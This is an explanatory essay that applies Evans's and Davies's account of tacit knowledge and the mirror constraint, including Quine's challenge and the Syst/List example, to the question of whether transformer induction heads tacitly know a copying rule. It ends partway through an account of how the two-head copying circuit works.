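# Tacit Knowledge of Rules and the Mirror Constraint, Applied to Copying Circuits in Transformers

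## The copying rule and three ways of having a rule

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. If the text has the form "A B ... A", where A and B are any two words and the dots are any text between B and the second A, a trained model will usually predict B. The model learns this behavior from training on large amounts of text, without a programmer writing it in. A short rule describes the behavior well: whatever came after A last time will come after A this time. What would have to be true of the model for it to know that rule, and not merely behave as if it did?

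Philosophers and linguists asked an older version of this question about people. English speakers can tell at once that some strings of words are sentences and others are not, yet few can state the grammar that separates them. Many linguists say that speakers know this grammar tacitly, and the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies tried to explain what that could mean. They proposed that a system tacitly knows a rule when a single causal factor inside it produces its behavior in all the cases the rule covers, so that the causes in the system mirror the derivations in a theory. This requirement is called the mirror constraint. Trained language models are a good place to test the proposal because researchers can read and change any number inside them and see what happens.

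### Tokens, running vectors and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks (Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can take in or put out, commonly tens of thousands or more. Each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that is learned in training and stands for the token inside the network.

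Every position in the text has a running vector. It starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, and the network then adds to it step by step; the technical name is the residual stream. The steps come in layers, one after another. Part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part consists of attention heads, and these are the only components that move information from one position to another. At position i, a head gives each position j, up to and including i itself, a weight aᵢⱼ. The weights add up to one. The head then reads something from each of those positions, in proportion to its weight, and adds the result to the running vector at i:

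xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

Here W is a table of numbers that training has fixed, so it is the same for every position and every text. The head computes the weights aᵢⱼ afresh each time from the running vectors. When aᵢⱼ is large, the head "attends to" position j. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is as the next one. Below, "predicting B" means giving B a high score.

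The copying rule is to predict token B if token A has just occurred again and B came directly after A earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later begins "The cat" again. A model that applies the rule one token at a time will produce "sat", then "on", and so on until it has repeated the whole passage. Olsson and colleagues trace this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The pair is the copying circuit, and its second head is the induction head.

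Ordinary prose is a poor test of copying because "sat" is fairly likely to follow "cat" anyway, so researchers use nonsense text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The model can predict the tokens only in the second half, and only by copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a single instance of copying. The last token in a 501-token sequence repeats the one at position 250, and the test measures the probability the model gives to the token at position 251 coming next.

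Transformers are good at copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measures how well attention heads in eight small open models pick out the position that copying requires. The scores range from 0.869 to 0.978, while a head attending at random would score about 0.011.

Olsson and colleagues write that induction heads are not "memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics", which record how often short strings of tokens occur in the training text. The rule applies whatever A and B are. Success on random tokens is evidence against such a table, because a model that had only stored which tokens usually go together could not predict arbitrary pairs. But the test does not rule out another kind of table, one with a separate instruction for each pair of tokens: if "cat sat" has occurred and "cat" comes again, predict "sat"; if "cat seven" has occurred and "cat" comes again, predict "seven"; and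 so on. With 50,000 tokens, this takes 2.5 billion instructions. The design is absurd, but a machine built this way would pass every random-token test used on transformers, and it would pass for a different reason than a machine with one instruction for all tokens.

### Conformity, explicit representation and tacit knowledge

Davies distinguished three ways in which a system can have a rule, and Budding applies the distinction to language models. The weakest is conformity, which requires only that the system's behaviour fit the rule, whatever produces that behaviour. A falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies in this sense (the example comes from Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*), though nobody supposes that anything inside the stone represents the law. The machine with 2.5 billion instructions conforms to the copying rule, as does any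 other device that gives the same outputs.

Explicit representation is the most demanding of the three ways of having a rule. The system contains the rule or fact as a stored item, which it finds and uses when needed. Budding's example is a question-answering program with the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in its database. When a user asks for the capital of France, the program retrieves the statement, which is part of the cause of the answer "Paris". A programmer with access to the database could read the statement there. Neural networks have no stored items of this kind. A network's response to an input depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and usually no single weight corresponds to a single fact or rule.

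Tacit knowledge lies between the two, and the standard example is an ordinary speaker's knowledge of the grammar of their language. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers have a particular grammar implicitly in mind, even though they could not write down its rules, and that the linguist's job is to find out which grammar it is. On his view, a grammar with different rules would be wrong even if it sorted strings into sentences and non-sentences just as well.

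Davies's definition keeps the idea but drops the reference to language. A transition is a step from an input to an output. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if an internal state or processor is a common factor in the causal explanation of the transitions that the rule covers. The rule need not be written down anywhere in the system. For the copying rule, the transitions are the steps from "cat sat ... cat" to "sat", from "cat seven ... cat" to "seven", and all others of the same form.

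Budding points out that tacit knowledge of a rule differs in practice from conformity to it. Saying that a system conforms to a rule only describes its outputs, which doesn't tell us what would happen if someone altered one of its parts. A claim of tacit knowledge does have such consequences. If one component is a common factor behind a range of transitions, changing that component should have effects across the range. Davies did not think that neural networks, or at least the more complex ones, could meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding thinks that transformers can, and that some probably do.

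### Quine's challenge

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone had given the middle grade a clear sense. He distinguished rules that *fit* behaviour, which truly describe it, from rules that *guide* behaviour, which are among its causes. He added that a rule guides behaviour only if the behaver knows the rule and can state it.

His illustration is a pair of schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars. One grammar is old-fashioned and relies on Latin; the other is the streamlined work of the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, which means that they pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys at both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. The grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them,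 because native speakers learned no rules apart from some schoolwork that made little difference.

Chomsky's position also requires that native speakers stand in an unconscious relation to one of the two grammars and not to the other, although their speech fits both. Quine asked what this could mean. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while its rival divides it into A and BC. Asking the speaker "what are the real parts of this sentence?" wouldn't help us tell which division is the speaker's own, because the meaning of that question is itself in doubt.

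Chomsky also can't support his claim about speakers' minds by appealing to simplicity. Quine replied that if every rival to the natural grammar is hopelessly complicated, the linguist can keep choosing the simplest grammar that fits and say nothing about what speakers have in mind. The claim about speakers' minds makes a difference only when two manageable grammars both fit.

Quine wrote that he could be brought to believe in the middle grade, and that this would depend partly on clearer criteria. He wanted the difference between two equivalent sets of rules to connect with how people are disposed to behave in observable circumstances. He allowed that judgements other than "this is a sentence" might supply the connection, such as a readiness to accept some transformations or inferences and not others.

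The copying rule raises the problem in a pure form because no behaviour could separate the rival versions of the rule. One instruction that covers all tokens and 2.5 billion instructions that each cover a pair give the same answer on every text that the vocabulary can spell. By contrast, Budding describes a network that tells cats from dogs and might be using either the ears or the pupils; an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate those two hypotheses. The single copying instruction is the simpler description, but a machine could still have the long list inside it. Asking a chatbot how it copies would help no more than asking the native speaker, since its reply is more output from the network whose workings are in question.

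Some actual models come close to the example of the two Danish schools. *Copy-Paste Language Models* compares ordinary transformers of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have an extra component made for copying. Both kinds can continue a repeated random sequence. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models have 13 to 15 induction heads, while the main body of the models with the extra component has only 4, as that component has taken over much of the copying. The two kinds do not behave exactly alike, because the ordinary models get worse as the repetition lies further back and the others hardly do. (Quine admitted a similar flaw in his own example, since the two real grammars differ at some points.) Still, someone who saw only that both kinds of model copy could not have guessed how differently they do it.

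### Davies's two replies

Davies answered Quine in two ways. The first was that the evidence need not come only from the subject's own behaviour. If the claim is that a speaker has a certain internal causal arrangement, then any evidence about that arrangement is relevant, whether or not it shows in what the speaker says or accepts.

This reply is hard to apply to people, since nobody can trace the causes of a single judgement of grammar through a living brain. It is much easier to apply to transformers. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods for finding circuits and for checking by intervention what the circuits cause. A researcher can disable one attention head and run the same text again, whereas Quine could do nothing comparable with his schoolboys.

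The second reply is that one must say what tacit knowledge is before asking how to detect it. Quine did not separate the two questions. He asked for evidence that would favour one grammar over its equivalent, and he took the lack of an agreed test as a reason to suspect that there was nothing to test for. Davies first asked what tacit knowledge consists in, and his answer was the causal common factor. On that account, the single instruction and the long list are different hypotheses about how a machine works inside, even though they predict the same outputs.

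This second reply seems the more important of the two. A complete printout of a transformer's weights is a kind of evidence Quine never considered, but readers can't use it to tell which set of rules is the model's own unless they know what arrangement of the weights would make it so. The reply also concedes less to Chomsky than it may appear to. Quine had called guidance "a matter of cause and effect" and then tied it to the ability to state the rule. Davies in effect keeps the causal requirement and drops the requirement that the rule can be stated. He offers a criterion of the sort Quine asked for, and leaves open whether speakers of English, or anything else, meet it.

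In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky's own answers to Quine were good enough, and argues against it.

### Why a rule inside a network matters

The question of rules in networks also arises in a dispute over what kind of machine the mind is. Connectionists model thought with networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another, while their classical opponents model it on the conventional computer, which operates on symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues that both sides believe in inner states that represent things, but only the classical side holds that these representations are built out of parts, as a sentence is, and that mental processes depend on how the parts are put together. A classical machine that finds any expression of the form "P and Q" on its tape writes down P, whatever P and Q are, and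 P is literally part of the original expression. In a connectionist network, a unit that stands for "A and B" may excite a unit that stands for "A", but the second unit is not part of the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for the classical side largely on the grounds that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. They also insisted that the dispute is not about explicit rules, because a classical machine can have its whole program wired in, with no rule stored anywhere. Only the symbols it works on must be explicit. The absence of a written copying rule in a transformer is therefore not evidence against either side. But the copying rule is much like the rule for "P and Q", since it takes anything of the form "A B ... A" and returns B, whatever A and B are. If a network that nobody designed for the purpose has come to work by such a rule, and does not just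 produce outputs that fit it, then it has at least something that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought characteristic of classical machines.

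## What the mirror constraint requires

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans set out his account of tacit knowledge and applied it to a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and F means "is bald", so "Fa" means that John is bald. Similarly, b stands for Harry and G means "is happy", so "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

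A theory of meaning for a language is a set of axioms from which one can derive a statement of each sentence's meaning. In the tradition of the philosopher Donald Davidson, these statements give the conditions under which the sentences are true. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, says philosophers hoped such theories would explain how people with finite abilities can learn a language in a finite time and understand sentences they have never encountered.

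One argument against a theory of English that simply lists the meaning of every sentence is that the list would never end, so nobody could have learned it. *Depiction and Composition*, a book chapter on whether pictures have meaningful parts as sentences do, points out that this argument doesn't apply to Evans's language, because anyone could memorise a list of a hundred meanings. If the list is still the wrong account of what a speaker knows, it must be wrong for some other reason.

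### A list and a derivation

The listiform theory of the language has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. One of them is:

"Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

One derives the meaning of "Fa" from this theory by copying out its axiom. "Fb" and "Ga" each have their own axiom, and nothing in the theory connects them with "Fa".

An articulated theory can manage with twenty axioms, one for each name and one for each predicate. Two of them are enough for "Fa":

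1. The name a denotes John.
2. A sentence that consists of F and a name is true if and only if the thing that the name denotes is bald.

"Fa" consists of F and the name a, so by axiom 2 it is true if and only if what a denotes is bald. By axiom 1, a denotes John. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is an axiom of the listiform theory. The derivation for "Fb" uses axiom 2 and the axiom for b, and the derivation for "Ga" uses axiom 1 and the axiom for G. Every derivation needs two axioms, and each axiom is used in ten derivations.

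Both theories yield the same hundred conclusions, so they are in the position of Quine's two grammars.

### One state for each expression

Evans proposed that to know a theory of meaning tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. He didn't think of these dispositions as beliefs, since a belief can serve any number of plans and these serve only speaking and understanding. Wright spells out what they are dispositions to do. A speaker tacitly knows that a denotes John if and only if the speaker has a disposition of the following kind:

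For any predicate Φ and property Ψ, if the speaker tacitly knows that Φ applies to exactly the things that are Ψ, and hears "Φa", the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is Ψ.

The disposition for the predicate F has the same form, with the roles exchanged:

For any name α and any object x, if the speaker tacitly knows that α denotes x and hears "Fα", then the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if x is bald.

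A speaker with both dispositions who hears "Fa" will judge that it is true if and only if John is bald, and so will a speaker who has memorised the list. The dispositions show up only in judgements about whole sentences, and the two speakers agree on all of those.

Evans therefore asked for dispositions in what he called a full-blooded sense, where ascribing a disposition means claiming that an underlying state causes the behaviour. The two theories then differ about what is inside the speaker. The listiform theory requires a hundred separate states, while the articulated theory requires only twenty. In the articulated theory, two states help to cause the speaker's reaction to any one sentence, and each state helps to cause the reactions to ten sentences.

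Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's nervous system would decide between these claims, but that evidence from learning and from loss could be gathered sooner. Ten well-chosen sentences can contain all twenty expressions, and a speaker who has worked out from such a sample what each expression contributes should understand the other ninety without being taught them. If illness or forgetting destroys the state for a, the speaker should lose all ten sentences that contain a and keep the rest, whereas someone who had memorised the list could lose "Fa" and keep "Ga".

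Wright objected to the order in which Evans ranked this evidence. He argued that neurophysiology can't outrank the facts about learning and loss, because those facts would determine which account of the nervous system we accepted. He is probably right about people. We can't tell which word a neuron serves by examining the neuron alone, so we would have to see which sentences a person can no longer understand when it is lost.

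### Davies's constraint

Davies turned Evans's idea into a general condition on theories and called it the mirror constraint. An early version, which *Depiction and Composition* quotes and criticises, is about learning. The axioms that yield the meanings of sentences s₁ to sₙ should also yield the meaning of another sentence s if and only if people who understand s₁ to sₙ can understand s without more training. Someone who understands "John is happy" and "Harry is sad" can understand "John is sad" without more training, so a theory with one axiom for each name and predicate passes and the list fails.

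The later version requires that wherever derivations in the theory share an axiom, the causal explanations of the corresponding transitions share a state or component. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, restates the account as a match between two structures, in which each proposition of the theory has its own element inside the person and the causal pattern among these elements duplicates the logical pattern in the theory. More formally, for each axiom A, let D(A) be the set of cases whose derivations use A. A system mirrors the theory if, for each A, it contains a distinct state S(A) that helps to cause the transitions in D(A) and no others that the theory covers.

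The words "distinct" and "no others" make the constraint run in both directions, so that shared axioms require shared causes and shared causes require shared axioms. Without them, only the first requirement would hold. Since the derivations in a listiform theory share no axioms, every system would then mirror the list, including a speaker with twenty neatly arranged states.

The mirror constraint does not favor a theory for being short. One can join the hundred axioms of the list with "and" to make a single axiom, but the resulting theory then requires a single state behind all hundred transitions. *Depiction and Composition* imagines a dim-witted population who have to learn each sentence of Evans's language separately. For these speakers the mirror constraint picks out the list. The chapter counts this against the constraint, because the sentences still consist of names and predicates,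 whatever the speakers' limitations. The objection is fair if the theory is meant to describe the *language*, and for that purpose the chapter prefers the structural constraint from Davies's early work, which concerns what one could rationally infer about a new sentence from the meanings of old ones. But if the question is what a particular speaker tacitly knows, the mirror constraint gives the right answer, because these speakers have only a list.

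The chapter describes another strange population, whose members are wired so that learning any one sentence triggers knowledge of all the others. The early version of the constraint implies that these speakers have the theory with one enormous axiom. On the causal version, they have a list if the trigger fills a hundred separate entries and each entry then produces the speaker's reactions to its own sentence. The trigger would explain how the speaker came to have the entries, but it would play no further part when the speaker hears "Fa". Speed of learning is good evidence of a common cause, but the early version mistakenly treats it as the common cause itself.

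### The five per cent difference

The articulated theory above has twenty axioms, but Evans's own, as Wright presents it, has twenty-one. The additional axiom comes from splitting up the axioms for the predicates. In the twenty-axiom theory, the axiom for F does two jobs. It connects F with baldness, and it also fixes what happens when F stands next to a name. The axiom for G fixes the same thing over again for G. In the longer theory, the axioms for the predicates do only the first job, and one further axiom does the second for all of them. The derivation for "Fa" now needs three axioms:

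1. The name a denotes John.
2. A thing satisfies F if and only if it is bald.
3. A sentence that consists of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the thing that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

Axiom 3, the compositional axiom, is used in all hundred derivations. Davies's 1987 paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory*, is subtitled "Can a five per cent difference matter?", where the five per cent is one axiom in twenty.

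Under the mirror constraint, the difference between the two theories matters if it corresponds to a difference in causes. The longer theory is true of a speaker who has a state for each name and predicate, plus a compositional state that helps to produce the reactions to all hundred sentences. The shorter theory is true of a speaker in whom the state for each predicate also combines that predicate with names. Losing the ability to understand the whole language is little help in telling which theory is true of a speaker. Loss of the compositional state would have that effect, but a head injury could have it too, even in a speaker who had no such state.

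A deeper problem with loss is that its patterns can mislead, as Davies showed with a thought experiment retold in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A speaker has an internal version of the hundred-axiom list and stores the hundred meanings in a memory of ten rows and ten columns. Two kinds of nutrient keep the memory cells alive, and when a supply fails, the meanings in the starved cells vanish. The supplies are laid out so that a failure removes the meanings of all sentences with a certain name, or all sentences with a certain predicate. Anyone who looked only at patterns of loss would conclude that this speaker had separate states for names and predicates, although the speaker is using a list and the pattern comes from the layout of the nutrient supplies.

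Davies thought the problem was that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. They preserve a meaning or let it be lost, whatever the meaning is. So he also asked what happens when the speaker revises a meaning. Suppose the speaker learns that a now stands for Harry. If a single state carries the contribution of a, one change to that state gives all ten sentences containing a their new meanings. "Fa" comes to mean that Harry is bald, "Ga" that Harry is happy, and so on. The speaker with the nutrient-fed memory has to change ten cells separately, because changing one does not affect the rest.

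How speakers revise their understanding also distinguishes the theory with twenty axioms from the one with twenty-one. Suppose the community decides that putting a predicate in front of a name will *deny* the predicate of the thing named, so that "Fa" means that John is not bald. Speakers with and without a separate compositional state agree on every sentence before the reform and after they have fully adjusted to it, but they adjust differently. A speaker with the separate state needs only one change to switch all hundred sentences to their opposites. A speaker without it needs ten changes, one for each predicate, and so might at some point have reversed F and G but not H.

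*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether revision solves the problem, since there may be an equivalent of the nutrient story for this test too. Such a story is easy to supply. For example, a clerk in the speaker's head could notice any change to one cell for a and make the matching change to the other nine. Revisions would then spread just as they do in an articulated speaker. But the clerk does nothing when the speaker merely hears "Fa" and understands it, which suggests requiring that the state changed in revision be the same state that helps cause the ordinary transitions. The clerk fails this condition, and so do the nutrients, which are always at work but can't pass on a new meaning. The essay's more general objection is harder to answer. Davies relies on a distinction between a cause that carries information and one that merely keeps things running, and according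 to the essay he never fully explained it.

### Syst and List

Davies later gave an example closer to the behaviour of a network, because it concerns the step from a string of symbols to an output. The task is to read aloud strings of three letters. Each place has five possible letters, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. Fifteen letter-sound rules cover all of them, one for each letter in each place. For instance, if b is one of the possible first letters, one rule connects an initial b with its sound.

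If the first letter is b, there are five choices for the second letter and five for the third, so the rule for initial b is used in 5 × 5 = 25 transitions from string to sound. The same is true of each of the other rules. Each transition uses three rules, one for each of the string's three letters. Counting by rule (15 × 25) or by transition (125 × 3) gives 375 uses in total.

Davies imagined two readers of these strings, Syst and List. Syst has fifteen states, one for each rule, and three of them together produce each pronunciation. List has 125 states, one for each string. Both pronounce every string correctly, so both conform to all fifteen rules, but only Syst has tacit knowledge of them. In List, the pronunciations of "bat" and "big" have no cause in common.

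If Syst forgets the rule for initial b, Syst loses all twenty-five strings that begin with b and keeps the other hundred. If List forgets one entry, List loses only that string. List would show Syst's pattern only if twenty-five separate failures happened to affect exactly the strings that begin with b. Revision distinguishes the two more sharply. Suppose a teacher corrects the reader's "bat" so that it now begins with the sound of v. If Syst revises the rule for initial b, "big" and the twenty-three other strings that begin with b also change without further correction, and each keeps its old vowel and ending. List changes only "bat" and still pronounces "big" the old way.

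| Theory | Axioms or rules | Number used in each derivation | Cases that each one covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sentences | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Names and predicates | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Names, predicates and combination | 21 | 3 | 10 (the compositional axiom covers 100) |
| List of strings | 125 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter-sound rules | 15 | 3 | 25 |

Syst and List are extreme cases, and a reader can fall between them. A reader could have thirty states, five for the initial letters and twenty-five for the endings ("at", "ig" and so on), with each pronunciation coming from two of them. This reader handles initial letters just as Syst does, so a change to initial b affects all twenty-five strings that begin with b. But the reader has no state for the vowel a. To change how a sounds, the reader has to revise five endings one after another, each of which serves five strings. Such a reader tacitly knows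 five of the fifteen rules, those for the initial letters, and merely conforms to the other ten. Tacit knowledge therefore has to be assessed rule by rule, because the general claim that a system "has learned the rules" doesn't distinguish the respects in which it is articulated from those in which it is a list.

### Wright's objections to Evans

Wright accepted that the evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubted that it gave any reason to prefer the articulated theory of meaning. One could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add notes about causes, such as that a single state of the nervous system helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing the name a. The annotated list would describe both the meanings and the causal structure. If that was all Evans wanted from a theory, he had, in Wright's words, "absolutely no basis" for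 insisting on axioms about what names denote.

Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, discusses Wright's criticisms and the answers Davies gave on Evans's behalf. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Miller's own reply that if a theory must yield the right meanings to be satisfactory, then it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. That seems correct, but Wright could say the same of his annotated list. The revision test gives a better answer. The notes must record not only that a state is involved in ten sentences but how those sentences would change if the state changed. Otherwise the notes will fit the nutrient supply as well as they fit a state for a name. To record how the sentences would change, one has to write that the state contributes John to each of them, and that a state which contributed Harry would change all ten in the same way. Such a note is an axiom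 about a name. So once Wright's list has enough notes to pass the test, the notes contain the articulated theory, and the hundred entries are no longer needed.

Wright also noticed that Evans's theory had twenty-one axioms, but Evans asked for only twenty states. He thought this was because the dispositions Evans describes for names and predicates already include the ability to combine them, since each is a disposition to judge a whole sentence correctly. If axioms merely describe dispositions, the compositional axiom adds nothing to the other twenty. Yet the theory can't derive the meaning of any sentence without that axiom, and Wright could think of no plausible way to add a separate disposition for it.

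This objection succeeds against Evans. Davies in effect answers that Evans had matched a theory of twenty-one axioms with a causal structure that suits a theory of twenty. Some speakers may have the further state and some may not, and the reform that turns every sentence into its denial would show which. The approach can therefore state as an empirical question what Wright took for a flaw in the whole approach. But both kinds of speaker have all the dispositions on Evans's list, so one can't define tacit knowledge by what a speaker is disposed to judge here and now. The definition has to mention the causes directly, as Davies's does.

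Wright's remaining complaint was that Evans's account is circular. Evans explains tacit knowledge of a name by what the speaker will judge *given* tacit knowledge of a predicate, and tacit knowledge of a predicate by what the speaker will judge given tacit knowledge of a name. Someone who doesn't already understand one of them can't learn what the other is. Wright compared this to a metal whose ductility we could describe only by mentioning a second property, which we could describe only by mentioning ductility. He granted that the circle reflects something true, since to understand a name is to understand sentences that contain it, provided one understands the rest. He also granted that a circular account can be informative if nobody offers it as an introduction to the concept. But he still wanted a better description of what the dispositions are.

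This is the least damaging of his complaints. Evans's requirement about states already avoids the circle. It requires twenty states, with two of them helping to cause each reaction and each of them helping to cause ten. This describes the whole arrangement at once, without using the words "tacit knowledge". We can then identify the state for a as the one that helps to cause reactions to only the ten sentences containing a. Davies's definition avoids the circle in the same way, since it begins with transitions and their causes. It does follow that no state by itself counts as tacit knowledge of a name. If a speaker had no predicates, a supposed state for a would produce no transitions, so nothing would make it a state for a.

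### Wright's alternative and Miller's reply

Wright's broader worry was that, if Evans was right, philosophers would need data on how people learn and lose words before they could decide which expressions should have axioms. They had collected no such data and had taken their categories of names and predicates more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege. Wright wanted an account that made sense of this practice.

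Wright used the homing pigeon as a model. To explain how pigeons find their way home from unfamiliar places, we can first design a program that takes a description of what a pigeon can sense and outputs a direction to fly in. We can do this without experiments and without assuming that pigeons have beliefs about navigation. We then ask how a physical device could run the program, and finally whether pigeons are devices of that kind, which is an empirical question. A theory of meaning would be the corresponding program for speakers. Wright required it to have finitely many axioms because we have no idea how to build a machine that contains infinitely many independent pieces of information. He added that the states that "embody" the program need not be dispositions, and that there need not be exactly one state for each axiom. He admitted that somebody would have to explain what it is for a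 system to embody information.

Miller argues that Wright's alternative presupposes the account of Evans and Davies and doesn't undercut it. One can write two programs for Evans's language, one with a hundred entries and one with twenty, without studying any speakers. Both are finite, and both give the right output for every sentence. If embodying a program requires only producing its outputs, every speaker embodies both, and the problem of Quine's schoolboys returns. If it requires more, something inside the speaker has to correspond to the difference between the programs. The obvious difference is that one program reuses an entry where the other uses separate ones, and a condition that ties this difference to causes is a mirror constraint.

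Miller seems to be right about this, but Wright's remark that the states need not correspond one to one with the axioms is a real alternative to the strictest reading of the constraint. Several components might jointly realise one axiom, or one component might serve several axioms through different aspects of its activity. Wright doesn't work out how loose the match could be before any program fitted any system. But the remark fits the definition of tacit knowledge, which requires a common factor in the causal explanation but doesn't require that factor to be a single part. This matters for a network with thousands of numbers in every component.

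### Rules that are not written down

Because Davies's definition allows for an internal state *or processor*, a system can have a rule that it doesn't store. Syst, for example, could be built in two ways. In one, a memory holds fifteen lines of text, each pairing a letter in a given position with a sound, and a reading device looks up the three lines it needs. This version is rule-explicit, because the system represents the rules themselves. The other version has fifteen small devices instead of text, and the device for initial b is built to produce the right sound whenever b comes first. This version is rule-implicit, because it represents letters and sounds, but the rules that take it from letters to sounds exist only in how the devices work.

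Both versions satisfy the mirror constraint. Removing either the line of text or the device for initial b spoils twenty-five strings, and altering either one alters all twenty-five together. One can also build List either way, with 125 lines of text or 125 devices, but neither version satisfies the constraint for the fifteen rules. Whether a system stores its rules is therefore a separate question from whether the cases under a rule have a common cause, and a printout of the memory would show only whether the rules are stored.

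No system could store all its rules. A machine that follows a written rule needs some procedure for reading the rule and acting on it. If that procedure were another written rule, the machine would need a further procedure to follow it, and so on without end. At some point there must be a mechanism that works in a certain way without following a written rule. Rule-explicit Syst's reading device is such a mechanism, and it is also a common factor in all 125 transitions. The device is a common factor behind a more general pattern, doing whatever the lines in the memory prescribe, so it isn't a sixteenth letter-sound rule.

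So the definition restricts only the state's causal role, not its form, and Heal uses an example to show how broad this makes it. She imagines someone who predicts what other people's hearts will do by experimenting on a spare heart they carry around. When told that a man has climbed three flights of stairs, this person puts the spare heart under a similar strain and reports the result. Each feature of the heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, influences a whole class of predictions. If one feature changes, those predictions change together, as they would if someone revised an axiom in a written theory of the heart. Heal concludes that, by Davies's account, the owner of the spare heart has a tacit theory of hearts. She reports two oddities that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke pointed out to her: such a theory seems guaranteed to be true, and it makes no sense to suppose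 that the owner might forget part of it.

Heal calls the result unfortunate because she is asking whether people predict one another's thoughts by using a theory or by running their own minds in imitation, and on this account the two are the same. The result does less harm to the claim that a system has a rule. The spare heart really is the common cause of the predictions, and a description that only listed the predictions would miss this. Whether such a state deserves to be called knowledge is a separate question, and *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* flatly denies that it does. The liberal form of the definition makes the question of having a rule worth asking about an attention head, which contains no sentences. The head's fixed table of numbers could work as one device that serves every token, or it could hold a very long list in compressed form. Which of these it does depends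 on how the numbers act on the running vectors.

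## How the copying circuit works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first worked out the copying circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which studied very small transformers, with at most two layers and typically twelve attention heads in each. They left out the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that works on every position separately, because they had made little progress in understanding it. In the two-layer model they analysed most closely, several heads in the second layer copied, and all depended on one head in the first. They named the copying heads induction heads, by analogy with inductive reasoning.

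### Where a head attends and what it writes

Each attention head has four matrices, or tables of trained numbers: Q, K, V and O. The first two decide where the head attends. The head multiplies the running vector at its own position i by Q to get a shorter vector, the query, and multiplies the running vector at each position j by K to get another, the key. The attention score is the dot product of the two, which means that the head multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

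sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

The head then turns the scores into its attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here k runs over all positions from 1 to i. Because of the exponential, a position whose score is a few points higher than the others' gets nearly all the weight. Q and K affect the score only through their product, so researchers treat them as a single query-key matrix. For any two running vectors, this matrix determines how strongly a position with the first attends to a position with the second.

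The other two matrices decide what the head moves. V extracts something from the running vector at position j, and O adds it to the running vector at position i. Their product is the output-value matrix, which appeared as W in the formula for an attention head. If U is the matrix that converts the final running vector into next-token scores, the head's direct contribution to those scores at position i is

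Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (U O V) xⱼ

Substituting the embeddings of all tokens for xⱼ gives a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is how much full attention to one token raises or lowers the score of another. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but the head doesn't store them. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, a running vector typically has 768 numbers and a query has 64, so the four matrices of one head hold fewer than 200,000 numbers in total.

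Once the attention weights are fixed, what a head writes depends only on the positions it attends to, which can cause odd mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that helps a one-layer model complete both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" each time. It therefore also promotes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

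### Why copying takes two heads

In the text "cat sat ... cat", a first-layer head at the second "cat" can compare only the tokens themselves. It could attend to "sat" if its query-key matrix gave a high score to "cat" paired with "sat", but the score would be just as high if "sat" had come after "dog". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the second "cat" and "sat" have no information in common at the start. One-layer models can still copy more crudely, by attending to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next and raising their output scores. This works for "cat sat" but not for an arbitrary pair such as "cat seven".

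With a second layer, the model can supply the missing information before it needs it:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and adds a record of the token there to the running vector. This is the previous-token head. It has to do this everywhere, because nothing in the text so far determines which token will come up again.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms its query from A and its keys from the records that the previous-token head has left. The highest score goes to the position marked "preceded by A", which is where B stands. This is the matching step.
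3. The induction head attends to that position, and its output-value matrix raises the score of the token there. This is the copying step.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. Olsson and colleagues point out that B's identity matters only in the copying step. It has almost no effect on whether the induction head attends to B, because the match depends on the token before B.

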